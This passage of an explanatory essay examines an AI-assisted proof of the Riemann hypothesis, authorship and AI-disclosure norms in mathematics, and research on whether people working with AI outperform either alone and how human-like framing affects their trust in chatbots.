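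*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a working guide in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote it with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from three ingredients. Rubinstein proves the first two, both estimates, from theorems in the literature. The third, the hard part, is an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. Rubinstein reduces it to thirteen hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright.

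On 2 December, Holtz (2026) drew on all three earlier efforts to give a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. In outline, if the zeta function had a zero off Riemann's line, that zero would leave a trace in a second function, built from a sum over certain primes. Holtz evaluates the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and shows that the trace would still be there. A suitable upper bound on an average of these values would rule out the trace, and therefore the zero, but Holtz does not derive this arithmetic bound.

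Both accounts stop at about the same point. People can now follow why the hypothesis would be true if a certain estimate held, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the proof of that estimate, which involves the chain of theta lifts. The least understood part of the argument therefore seems to be the part where Alpöge was most in awe of Claude.

That could change within weeks. A day before Holtz's paper, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

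### Can the pair understand what neither does?

Chen and colleagues allow a claim about understanding to apply to a model and its helper together. Alpöge knows the strategy and why he chose the setting, and Claude can presumably explain a given lemma if asked. Perhaps the two of them together understood the proof in November, although neither did alone.

On the ability account, we can test whether the pair jointly understood the argument by asking what they could do with it. They could extend it, since they also proved the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, and Alpöge expects to go further. They could also correct mistakes, since Lean would otherwise have rejected the result. But they could not explain the argument to anyone else in a usable form, and Alpöge's remark that he can't produce anything readable suggests that they could not explain it very well to him either.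 So the pair did understand the argument, but they were better at extending it than at explaining it. Joint understanding would not make Claude a partner, just as it did not make LOOK-UP one.

Rubinstein's guide is a better example of what people hope to get from joint understanding. Rubinstein, an expert in the subject, and three models turned uncommented code into a guide that a number theorist can study, including a list of the published results the code relies on. He probably could not have done this alone in two days. The models might have produced a guide without him, but someone would then have had to work out whether it was any good.

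### Proof without insight

Mathematicians were already arguing about this before November, because in September OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In *After Math*, a response to that announcement, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguished logical proofs, which a mechanical procedure can check, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true. Now a company can produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede call such a proof an answer and reserve the word "solution" for a proof that is both correct and intelligible.

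Both kinds of failure occurred on the day of the Riemann announcement. Alpöge's files established the theorem, but nobody could read them. Torres describes how Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft was written for people to read, but within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it, and it has not established the theorem.

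De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than certainty, but their vocabulary understates the value of certainty. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité who uses language models heavily, is more careful in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He cares most about creating concepts and explaining *why* something is true. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still did not see why the answer was true, he would consider the work unfinished. But he also thinks that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value, whether or not he finds the proof illuminating. The Riemann hypothesis is a clear case, since thousands of published results assume it and are now on firm ground.

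In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford goes further, comparing mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems to cancer researchers who would refuse a quick cure because they valued running experiments. He argues that discoveries add to public knowledge whoever makes them, and that people can study an AI's proof afterwards. His argument assumes a checkable, *human-readable* proof, but the Riemann proof did not arrive in that form. Tao (2026) had already worried in September, before OpenAI's announcement, that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. The work by Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz is some evidence for Juhász's view, since the unreadable proof attracted people to the problem instead of driving them away. But hardly any other theorem would attract so many experts to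 explain it, and the hundreds of lesser results that OpenAI released in October may wait a long time for readers.

Complaints about AI-written exposition are common even when the proofs are short enough to read. Idrissi finds that models write paragraphs that look reasonable individually, but the text as a whole lacks direction. The models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. In August Alpöge and Claude had solved another old problem, about whether a six-dimensional sphere can carry a certain kind of geometry based on complex numbers. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, reports that Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford found their paper of nearly 100 pages "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed, and said he had been too excited to spend time explaining the result clearly. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago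 then wrote a clearer note.

That episode makes it hard to blame the model alone. Alpöge was in a hurry both times, and a patient author might have got a much better text out of Claude. But if good exposition requires a patient human author, a large part of the work still belongs to the human. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should emphasize being first to prove something less and digesting proofs more, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

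### Credit, disclosure and answering for the work

Mathematicians have not agreed on what to call the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities call it "Alpöge's proof" and congratulate "him on this achievement". Rubinstein and Holtz write "Alpöge/Claude", with the slash normally used between two people's names. Anthropic, by contrast, calls the August paper "Claude's paper" and credits Sumner with writing the prompts.

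Journals are stricter than this usage suggests. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises many scholarly journals, said that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Newer rules concern disclosure. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that the publisher Springer told the editors of one journal that it would require statements about AI use in all new submissions by the end of 2026.

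Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, also looked at what people disclose without being forced to. He opened every new paper posted in two areas of mathematics over five days in September, 152 in all, and sorted them by their statements about AI:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
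| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

As De Bie says, a third of the papers is probably an underestimate of AI use in the mathematics, because some of the 85 papers without a statement must have involved AI too, though the figures don't show how many. Four in five papers with a statement reported using AI for the mathematics, but authors who used it had more reason to write a statement. De Bie wrote to every paper's authors and asked them to add or improve their statements. Some refused to name the model they had used. He recommends that authors specify the model, the theorems or sections it worked on, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review.

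In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer writes that, in his experience, vague disclosure rules accomplish little. He served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that had such a rule. Of the 42 papers he was assigned, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One of them received good marks from experts who had read the polished opening pages and had not noticed that the later proofs were empty. The people who submitted another paper confirmed that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past the referees, and they planned to use the referees' comments to train their model.

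People who say an author must answer for a work usually have several duties in mind. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that whoever proves a theorem has to explain it, say which steps are new and which are well known, and improve on earlier explanations that were poor. Someone must also vouch for the proof's correctness and repair it if it fails. Idrissi is happy for an AI to suggest the key idea of a proof, but he will not sign an argument just because it sounds convincing. He has other models look for errors and then reads the argument critically himself, because models tend to make the same mistakes and their agreement is weak evidence that the proof is correct.

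Lean has largely relieved Alpöge of the duty to vouch for the proof, because readers can rely on the checkers and the people who ran them instead of his word that the Riemann hypothesis is true. His other duties remain, and at first he met them only in part. His statement names some of the new ideas and their sources, but a reader can't tell from 17 million uncommented lines which steps are new or whose theorems they use. Claude can't take over those duties. It can answer questions about a lemma, and it helped Rubinstein explain the argument, but, like Ruth's agent, it has nothing to lose if the explanation is wrong.

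Mathematicians still value being able to ask a person about a result. In September, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced an earlier AI-assisted result on fluids, Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao by phone, which Tao (2026) called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Tao also noted that the Riemann proof at least has a human author who can help people digest it. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and a series of talks. For now, he can explain why he chose the setting and where the idea of the chain came from, but number theorists with questions about the parts he has not mastered will have to search the code or ask Claude.

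## Whether people and AI do better together

Researchers can't repeat the autumn of 2026 to see whether Claude would have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. For smaller tasks, they can make this comparison by giving the same questions to people alone, an AI system alone, and people with the system's help.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without help, they were right 55% of the time. The AI system alone was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its answers before deciding were right 69% of the time. These figures allow two comparisons:

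- Augmentation is the amount by which a person with AI outperforms the person alone, here 69 − 55 = 14 points.
- Synergy is the amount by which a person with AI outperforms whichever of the two does better alone, here 69 − 73 = −4 points.

The AI system helped people a great deal, but a website that wanted as few mistakes as possible should have left the people out. Cabrera and colleagues also had people classify pictures of birds, with the same interface and an AI system of the same accuracy, and the result was very different:

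| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Augmentation | 14 points | 9 points |
| Synergy | −4 points | 9 points |

Augmentation was larger in the task where synergy was negative, so neither measure can be used in place of the other. Augmentation is the natural measure when a person has to make the decision anyway, for legal or safety reasons. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that most people who discuss the potential of combining humans and AI assume the combination will outperform both, since otherwise one could use whichever is better alone. Many experiments cannot test this assumption. The Procter & Gamble experiment, for example, had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it could measure augmentation but not synergy.

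### The average over 420 papers

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a much larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents find the experiments, read them and extract the numbers, and they repeat the search on a schedule to keep the analysis up to date. The researchers started in June with 1,759 papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent follows citations to and from every paper that qualifies, and newly accepted papers become starting points for the next round. By 26 October the search had found 15,495 papers. One agent kept 2,403 of them after reading titles and abstracts, and another kept 420 after looking for the full texts.

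Eligible papers had to be peer-reviewed, be written in English and report how well people performed a task both alone and with generative AI. The agent recorded the averages, the spread of the scores, the number of participants and features such as the type of task. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did an agent built on a model from a different company. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full texts, and found no wrong average, spread or sample size. These checks suggest that the recorded numbers are accurate, but they were too small to show how many eligible papers the agents missed.

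Some experiments measure correct answers and others measure minutes or marks for creativity, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a slight correction for small samples. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 marks.

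Across 1,955 such comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working alone. But only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, also tested the AI system alone. In those, synergy was negative (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18), meaning that people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about three and a half marks on the imaginary exam.

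When the researchers removed the eight experiments that differed most from the rest, the negative result shrank to −0.20 but remained clearly below zero, so it does not depend on a few extreme experiments. The positive result for augmentation may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

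Results vary widely around both averages. The researchers estimate that chance explains only about 7% of the variation in augmentation and 6% in synergy. The rest reflects real differences in tasks, people, AI systems and ways of working, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular case.

Some of these differences are systematic. People gained more from AI when it was better than they were at the task, which was mostly true of tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. They also gained more when the AI system explained its answers. Both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI divided the work. But the researchers tested many features separately, though these often occur together. An experiment in which people and AI divide the work may also have a more suitable task or better-trained participants.

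The group's 2024 analysis found much the same pattern in experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, which mostly used older kinds of AI that classified or predicted things. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. Synergy was negative for decisions (−0.27) and positive for creating things such as texts or images (0.19), though the positive figure came from only 34 comparisons and the true effect could easily be zero. Since the two analyses share almost no studies, their agreement is good evidence that combining people with AI often works badly, even with quite different kinds of AI.

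This evidence is weaker for the newest models, because peer review takes time and most of the experiments must have used models well behind those of late 2026. Better models should increase augmentation, but they could make synergy harder. If a model alone is right 98% of the time, a person working with it can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points and can easily lower it by more.

### Good advice overruled and bad advice accepted

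The people judging hotel reviews with the AI system's answers scored 69%. They would have scored 73% by always accepting those answers, and about 64%, halfway between the system's accuracy and their own, by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with it. If they had always known who was right, they could have reached about 88%. This last estimate assumes that people and the system made their mistakes independently, so that both were wrong in 0.45 × 0.27, or 12%, of cases.

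On the bird task, the coin would have given 77% and perfect judgement about 95%. People reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. Someone who knows birds can see that the system has confused two species, whereas someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for judging the system's advice. This is a hypothesis, but the 2024 analysis fits it. Synergy averaged 0.46 where people alone were better than AI alone, and −0.54 where AI alone was better.

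People make two kinds of mistake with AI advice. They sometimes accept errors they could have caught by checking, and they sometimes overrule correct advice because they dislike taking it from a machine or are too sure of their own view. Telling people to trust AI less reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second, and telling them to trust it more does the opposite. Synergy improves only if people get better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

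That is hardest when they most need help. If the model knows more about rare diseases than the doctor with the perplexing case, she is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. She may well make a better diagnosis with the model than without it, yet do worse than if she had copied its answer. Dividing the work could avoid some of this. For instance, the model could list possible diagnoses, and she could examine the patient for signs that distinguish them. Hardly anyone had tested such arrangements by 2024. In more than 95% of the combinations in that analysis, the AI system gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

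### Whether people can learn when to trust it

Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed how the experiments in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis treated participants. A typical participant came for one session, had no practice, completed 30 trials and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants this feedback.

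Average synergy, again measured by g, differed between the studies with and without it:

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI system explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback seems to matter most when the AI explains its answers. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. This may be because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Without feedback, people can judge an explanation only by how good it sounds, but if they learn the right answer after each case, they can begin to notice which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

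The evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with negative synergy is fairly strong, since that interval lies entirely below zero. The hopeful result for explanations with feedback is much less certain, because it rests on 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had higher synergy for another reason. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

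*AutoAnalysis* linked explanations to greater augmentation, which need not conflict with this. An explanation could persuade people to accept more of a good system's answers, so that they score higher than they would alone but still lower than the system by itself.

Even if feedback works, many people who use AI for serious decisions don't get it soon enough to learn from it. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, but a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out if the patient goes to another hospital.

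### A skill apart from skill at the task

People also differ in how well they work with AI, and those who are best at a task are not always best at doing it with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found a way to separate the two abilities. They used data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In simplified notation, their statistical model is:

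- Alone: probability of a right answer = f(θ − β)
- With AI: probability of a right answer = f(κ − β − γ)

Here θ is the person's ability alone and κ is their ability with AI. β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is the change in that difficulty when they have AI. The function f turns any number into a probability. For example, f(0) is 50%, f(1) is about 73% and f(2) is about 88%. Because many people answered each question, some alone and others with AI, the model can estimate people's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions.

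A version with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted people's answers better than a version with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This is probably too low, since three questions are a poor measure of ability. Among participants who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64. So people who do well alone usually do well with AI too, but there are many exceptions.

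On average, people alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points, and working with Llama raised it by about 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but in this report's terms they are augmentation, because they are gains over the person alone. There was also some synergy in the strict sense, because people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The average person outperformed Llama, so augmentation and synergy are roughly the same in that case.

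People improved even on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were not merely copying its answers. But the same method, applied to older data, showed that 1,621 people who received advice and explanations from an AI system and could not reply to it did worse than people working alone on every question the system got wrong. Conversation may explain the difference, since a person can ask a chatbot to justify a step or try another approach, but the tasks and the AI systems also differed.

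Theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows and wants, was one trait that predicted how well people did with AI. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each person's messages for signs of it, such as supplying facts that the chatbot would lack. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but there was no clear sign that they did better alone. Each person also tended to get better responses on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind, which a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain. People's ability to do the task alone did not predict the quality of the responses they got.

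Studies of human teams have similarly found that theory of mind predicts how well people work in a team but not alone. The parallel is suggestive, but a clear and complete message will get a better response whether or not its writer has thought about what the chatbot knows. Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the length, spelling and readability of messages, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They acknowledge that they have not shown theory of mind to be the cause of the improvement.

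### What developers feel and what they finish

People who call AI a collaborator often rely on their own sense of how much it helps. The best-known evidence that this sense can be wrong comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers work on real tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it had saved them around a fifth of their time.

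That result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

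METR (2026) considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

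People's own estimates have continued to rise. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median estimate was that AI made people three times as fast but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. These estimates can both be true, because AI can speed up work that has little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even if few people need the chart. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and judged both claims to be exaggerated.

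*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, similarly found that positive results were most common in studies that asked people about their productivity, and that objective measures gave more neutral and negative results. But *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which participants underestimated how much the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had helped them.

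Measured gains can be large in favourable conditions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had told them to double their output and put no limit on their AI budgets. Individual developers produced about 1.5 times as much once they used AI. The company's total output rose 2.09 times, but the rest of that increase affected everyone at once and could have had other causes. The study used a single measure of activity, which excludes later work such as colleagues' time reviewing the code. The choice of measure matters because, in a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more software.

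Since few developers now want to work without AI, METR has also tried comparing one model with another. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks best suited to AI. The result shows how quickly the benefit of working with AI is growing, but not how large it is compared with working without it.

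Developer trials that compare work with and without AI measure augmentation, which is how much AI helps the developer. As agents become able to finish more tasks alone, it will matter more whether the developer still improves the result. Testing that requires a third condition in which the agent does the task alone.

### Synergy without a partner

The negative average in *AutoAnalysis* does not prove that AI systems are not collaborators, because human groups also often do worse than their best member. Members of a quiz team are still playing together when they outvote the one person who knows the answer. Researchers who study human groups use a separate term, "strong synergy", for groups that beat their best member, which would be unnecessary if all groups did. If a human colleague with an accuracy of 73% had advised the people judging hotel reviews, and they had again scored 69%, we would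 conclude that they had used the advice poorly, not that the colleague was a tool.

Positive synergy is equally weak evidence of partnership. Someone who knows birds fairly well will identify them better with a field guide than either would alone. Synergy can even occur without interaction. Berger and colleagues note that it is well documented when a statistical formula combines separate judgements from people and AI. For example, a doctor and a model could each estimate the chance that a patient has preeclampsia, and a program could average the two estimates. The average might be more accurate than either estimate, although neither the doctor nor the model had responded to the other.

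The figures also leave out some of the cases people care about most. The 2024 analysis required scores for the person alone and the AI system alone, so it could not include tasks that only the two together could do. The Riemann hypothesis may have been such a task in November, but we can't determine that from average scores on multiple-choice questions.

Acting together requires each side to respond to the other, so how people and AI reached a score is more informative than the score itself. Riedl and Weidmann looked for signs of this responsiveness in their data. If a chatbot adapted to the person using it, particular people should have done better or worse with AI on particular kinds of question than their ability and the difficulty would predict. They found almost no such pattern. One explanation is that the people adapted to the chatbots but the chatbots did not adapt to them. The test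 is indirect and the two models are old, but researchers could repeat the test with a current agent that keeps notes on the person it works with.

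## How human-like descriptions mislead users

In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people tended to do better with a chatbot when their messages allowed for gaps in its information, for example by supplying missing facts. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a colleague may leave those facts out, since a colleague would often know them already.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, often felt it understood them, although it did little more than rearrange their sentences. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare sensing a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. They think people may respond this way even when they know they are talking to a program.

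A system can seem human-like because of how other people describe it, as when a journalist writes that a model "thinks", because a company sells it as a companion or partner, or because of how the system itself talks. Most experiments vary only one of these, so a result about newspaper articles is weak evidence about a chatbot that tells a lonely user "I'm here for you".

### Words in articles and advertisements

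Experiments so far give little support to critics' frequent claim that words such as "thinks" and "understands" inflate people's expectations of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people in the United States seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. About half read a version with human terms, and the rest read the same articles without them. For example, the first group read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the second group read "the mechanisms behind them" instead.

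Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, such as who is responsible when it causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will match human doctors and teachers. For 12 of the 13 measures, the results favoured no effect of the wording, and the result for the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, the results favoured no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, about teachers.

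Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of its effect on society became more negative. Hou and colleagues calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not, a ratio called a Bayes factor. One reading session can therefore change people's minds, but the choice between "think" and "mechanisms" had little or no effect.

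However, most of these questions were about AI in general. A reader might keep the same opinion of AI's effect on society and still trust a model more with a legal question after reading that it understands the law. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested trust in particular products. They invented eight pairs of similar products, including two legal advisers and two health apps, and wrote short descriptions of each product with and without human terms. Each of the 954 participants chose between the two products in every pair, one described in human terms and the other in plain ones. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, they chose the one described in human terms 51% of the time, which is no different from chance.

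In the first of two studies by Inie and colleagues, words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", seemed to increase trust, but the result probably had more to do with the products than with the words. Participants chose the products described this way 56.5% of the time, and these products were all recommendation systems and personal assistants. The second study used words for thinking to describe tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the preference disappeared (49.8%). The recommendation systems and assistants kept an advantage of about the same size when described with a different kind of human-like wording.

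Results for the two legal advisers went in opposite directions. Of the people who chose "JurisDecide", 54% had read its human-like description, compared with 43% of those who chose "Judy". Participants who explained their choices often mentioned what was at stake. One, for example, would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested a subtler contrast in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. Their 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" AI or "reliable" AI and then judged three scenarios about AI in cars. According to Hou and colleagues' summary, the choice of word made no difference overall.

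These findings don't prove that human-like wording is harmless, because participants read short texts only once and didn't have to act on an answer. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure could have an effect that one session does not. People may also have already read so many articles describing machines as thinking that reading one more or one fewer has no effect.

### Machine, tool or companion

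Giving a system a role had a clearer effect on what people believed about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 people in the United States either no video or one of three videos about language models, each less than five minutes long. One video explained how the models produce text, another explained which tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

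The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose by about half a point each for thinking and emotion but did not change for bodily capacities. Emotion still scored only 2.15, near the bottom of the scale, so few viewers can have believed that a chatbot has a rich emotional life. Companion-video viewers also trusted the models' answers less than tool-video viewers did (4.31 against 4.77).

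Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found the same effect on beliefs. This time participants also answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one answer, for example, participants read that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there had been completely banned.

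The videos had no clear effect on how often people accepted Theta's answers overall. People accepted them 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% with no video. But the machine video made people warier of contradictions. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85% when Theta was consistent to 62% when it contradicted itself, compared with a fall from 87% to 57% among those who had seen the machine video.

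Companies that sell AI for work are more likely to call it a partner or teammate than a companion. These words may have different effects because "partner", unlike "companion", suggests someone who can do the job. The experiment is therefore better evidence about chatbots that people use for friendship than about the doctor's diagnostic assistant.

### A name, an emoji and a warmer tone

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how a chatbot talks. In it, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like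 version had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style.

People rated the first version as more human-like by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but not as more intelligent, competent or conscious. The researchers measured trust with a game in which participants decided how many points to entrust to the chatbot. Trust in the two versions was almost identical (d = 0.002, where d is almost the same measure as Hedges' g). People sent more messages to the human-like version, but the effect was small (d = 0.25).

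These averages hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's stated trust and their tendency to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human name and manner but without the warmth reduced both. These country results are exploratory because each version had about 100 people per country. A chat about cooking gives people little reason to worry about misplaced trust, so the lack of an average effect on trust may not extend to medical or financial advice.

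The chatbot was not allowed to claim to have a body or emotions, so the experiment tested a human-like manner but not the effect of a system saying that it cares about the user or understands how they feel.

An earlier study by the same team, with 1,100 people in ten countries, illustrates how much the answers depend on the question. When participants rated the chatbot on a scale, 75% said it was at least somewhat conscious. When they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and a quarter whether it understood their point of view.

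### Competence matters more than feeling

Human-like cues may not increase reliance, partly because people distinguish between a system that can think and one that can feel. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans to rate how far ChatGPT has capacities such as reasoning, memory, happiness and guilt. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average was 59 for capacities related to intelligence and 12 for those related to feeling.

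The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. They could change each answer after seeing what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the people receiving it. They switched in 58% of the cases where the advice conflicted with their first answer, and their accuracy did not improve.

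People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it had more feeling took slightly less. Belief that it was conscious also had a weak negative correlation with taking its advice (−0.10), but a positive correlation with stated trust in its advice in general (0.25). Surveys that measure only stated trust can therefore give the wrong idea of who will follow a chatbot's advice.

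These are correlations, so they do not show that making ChatGPT seem more intelligent would make people take more of its advice. People also have no reason to want an adviser with feelings for a question about populations. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 2,000 conversations and found that a model's warmth predicted both trust and how human it seemed. Competence predicted trust but not how human the model seemed. The effects were stronger for personal topics such as relationships.

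In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied 1,256 people who used an AI financial adviser. Among users with little financial knowledge, those who found the adviser more human-like saw less risk in its recommendations, partly because they thought it more capable. Among users with more financial knowledge, those who found it more human-like saw more risk.

If competence leads people to take advice, "it understands your case" may be a riskier claim than "it is your companion", because the first implies that the system is good at the job. But experiments by Inie and colleagues suggest that people don't automatically believe such claims when they read them in a product description. The claim will do more harm when something else seems to confirm it, such as a run of good answers or an impressive explanation.

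### From one skill to the next

When a person can do one thing, others usually expect them to be able to do related things. Viewers of the companion video made similar inferences about models. Even when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities the video had mentioned, these viewers rated models higher on the other 35 than the other groups did.

Such inferences are risky because models' abilities do not come in the same combinations as people's. A model may write an excellent explanation of a disease but misread a scan, or miscount objects in a picture but be very good at mathematics.

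Experience seems to correct the mistake a little. In the second video experiment, people who had just watched the companion video rated models' thinking capacities at 5.83 on average, compared with 5.41 for those who had also worked through the eight questions with Theta. But Theta contradicted itself in half its answers, which is hard to miss. Someone whose assistant is nearly always right has far fewer chances to correct the mistake, and the first may come in a case that matters.

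### Fluency, speed and confidence

In conversation, a clear and immediate answer is some evidence that the speaker knows the subject, because people who don't know tend to hesitate or change the topic. A language model can produce an equally fluent paragraph with or without such knowledge. *The Embodied Hijack* describes earlier research in which people took fluent output as evidence of understanding even when the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise.

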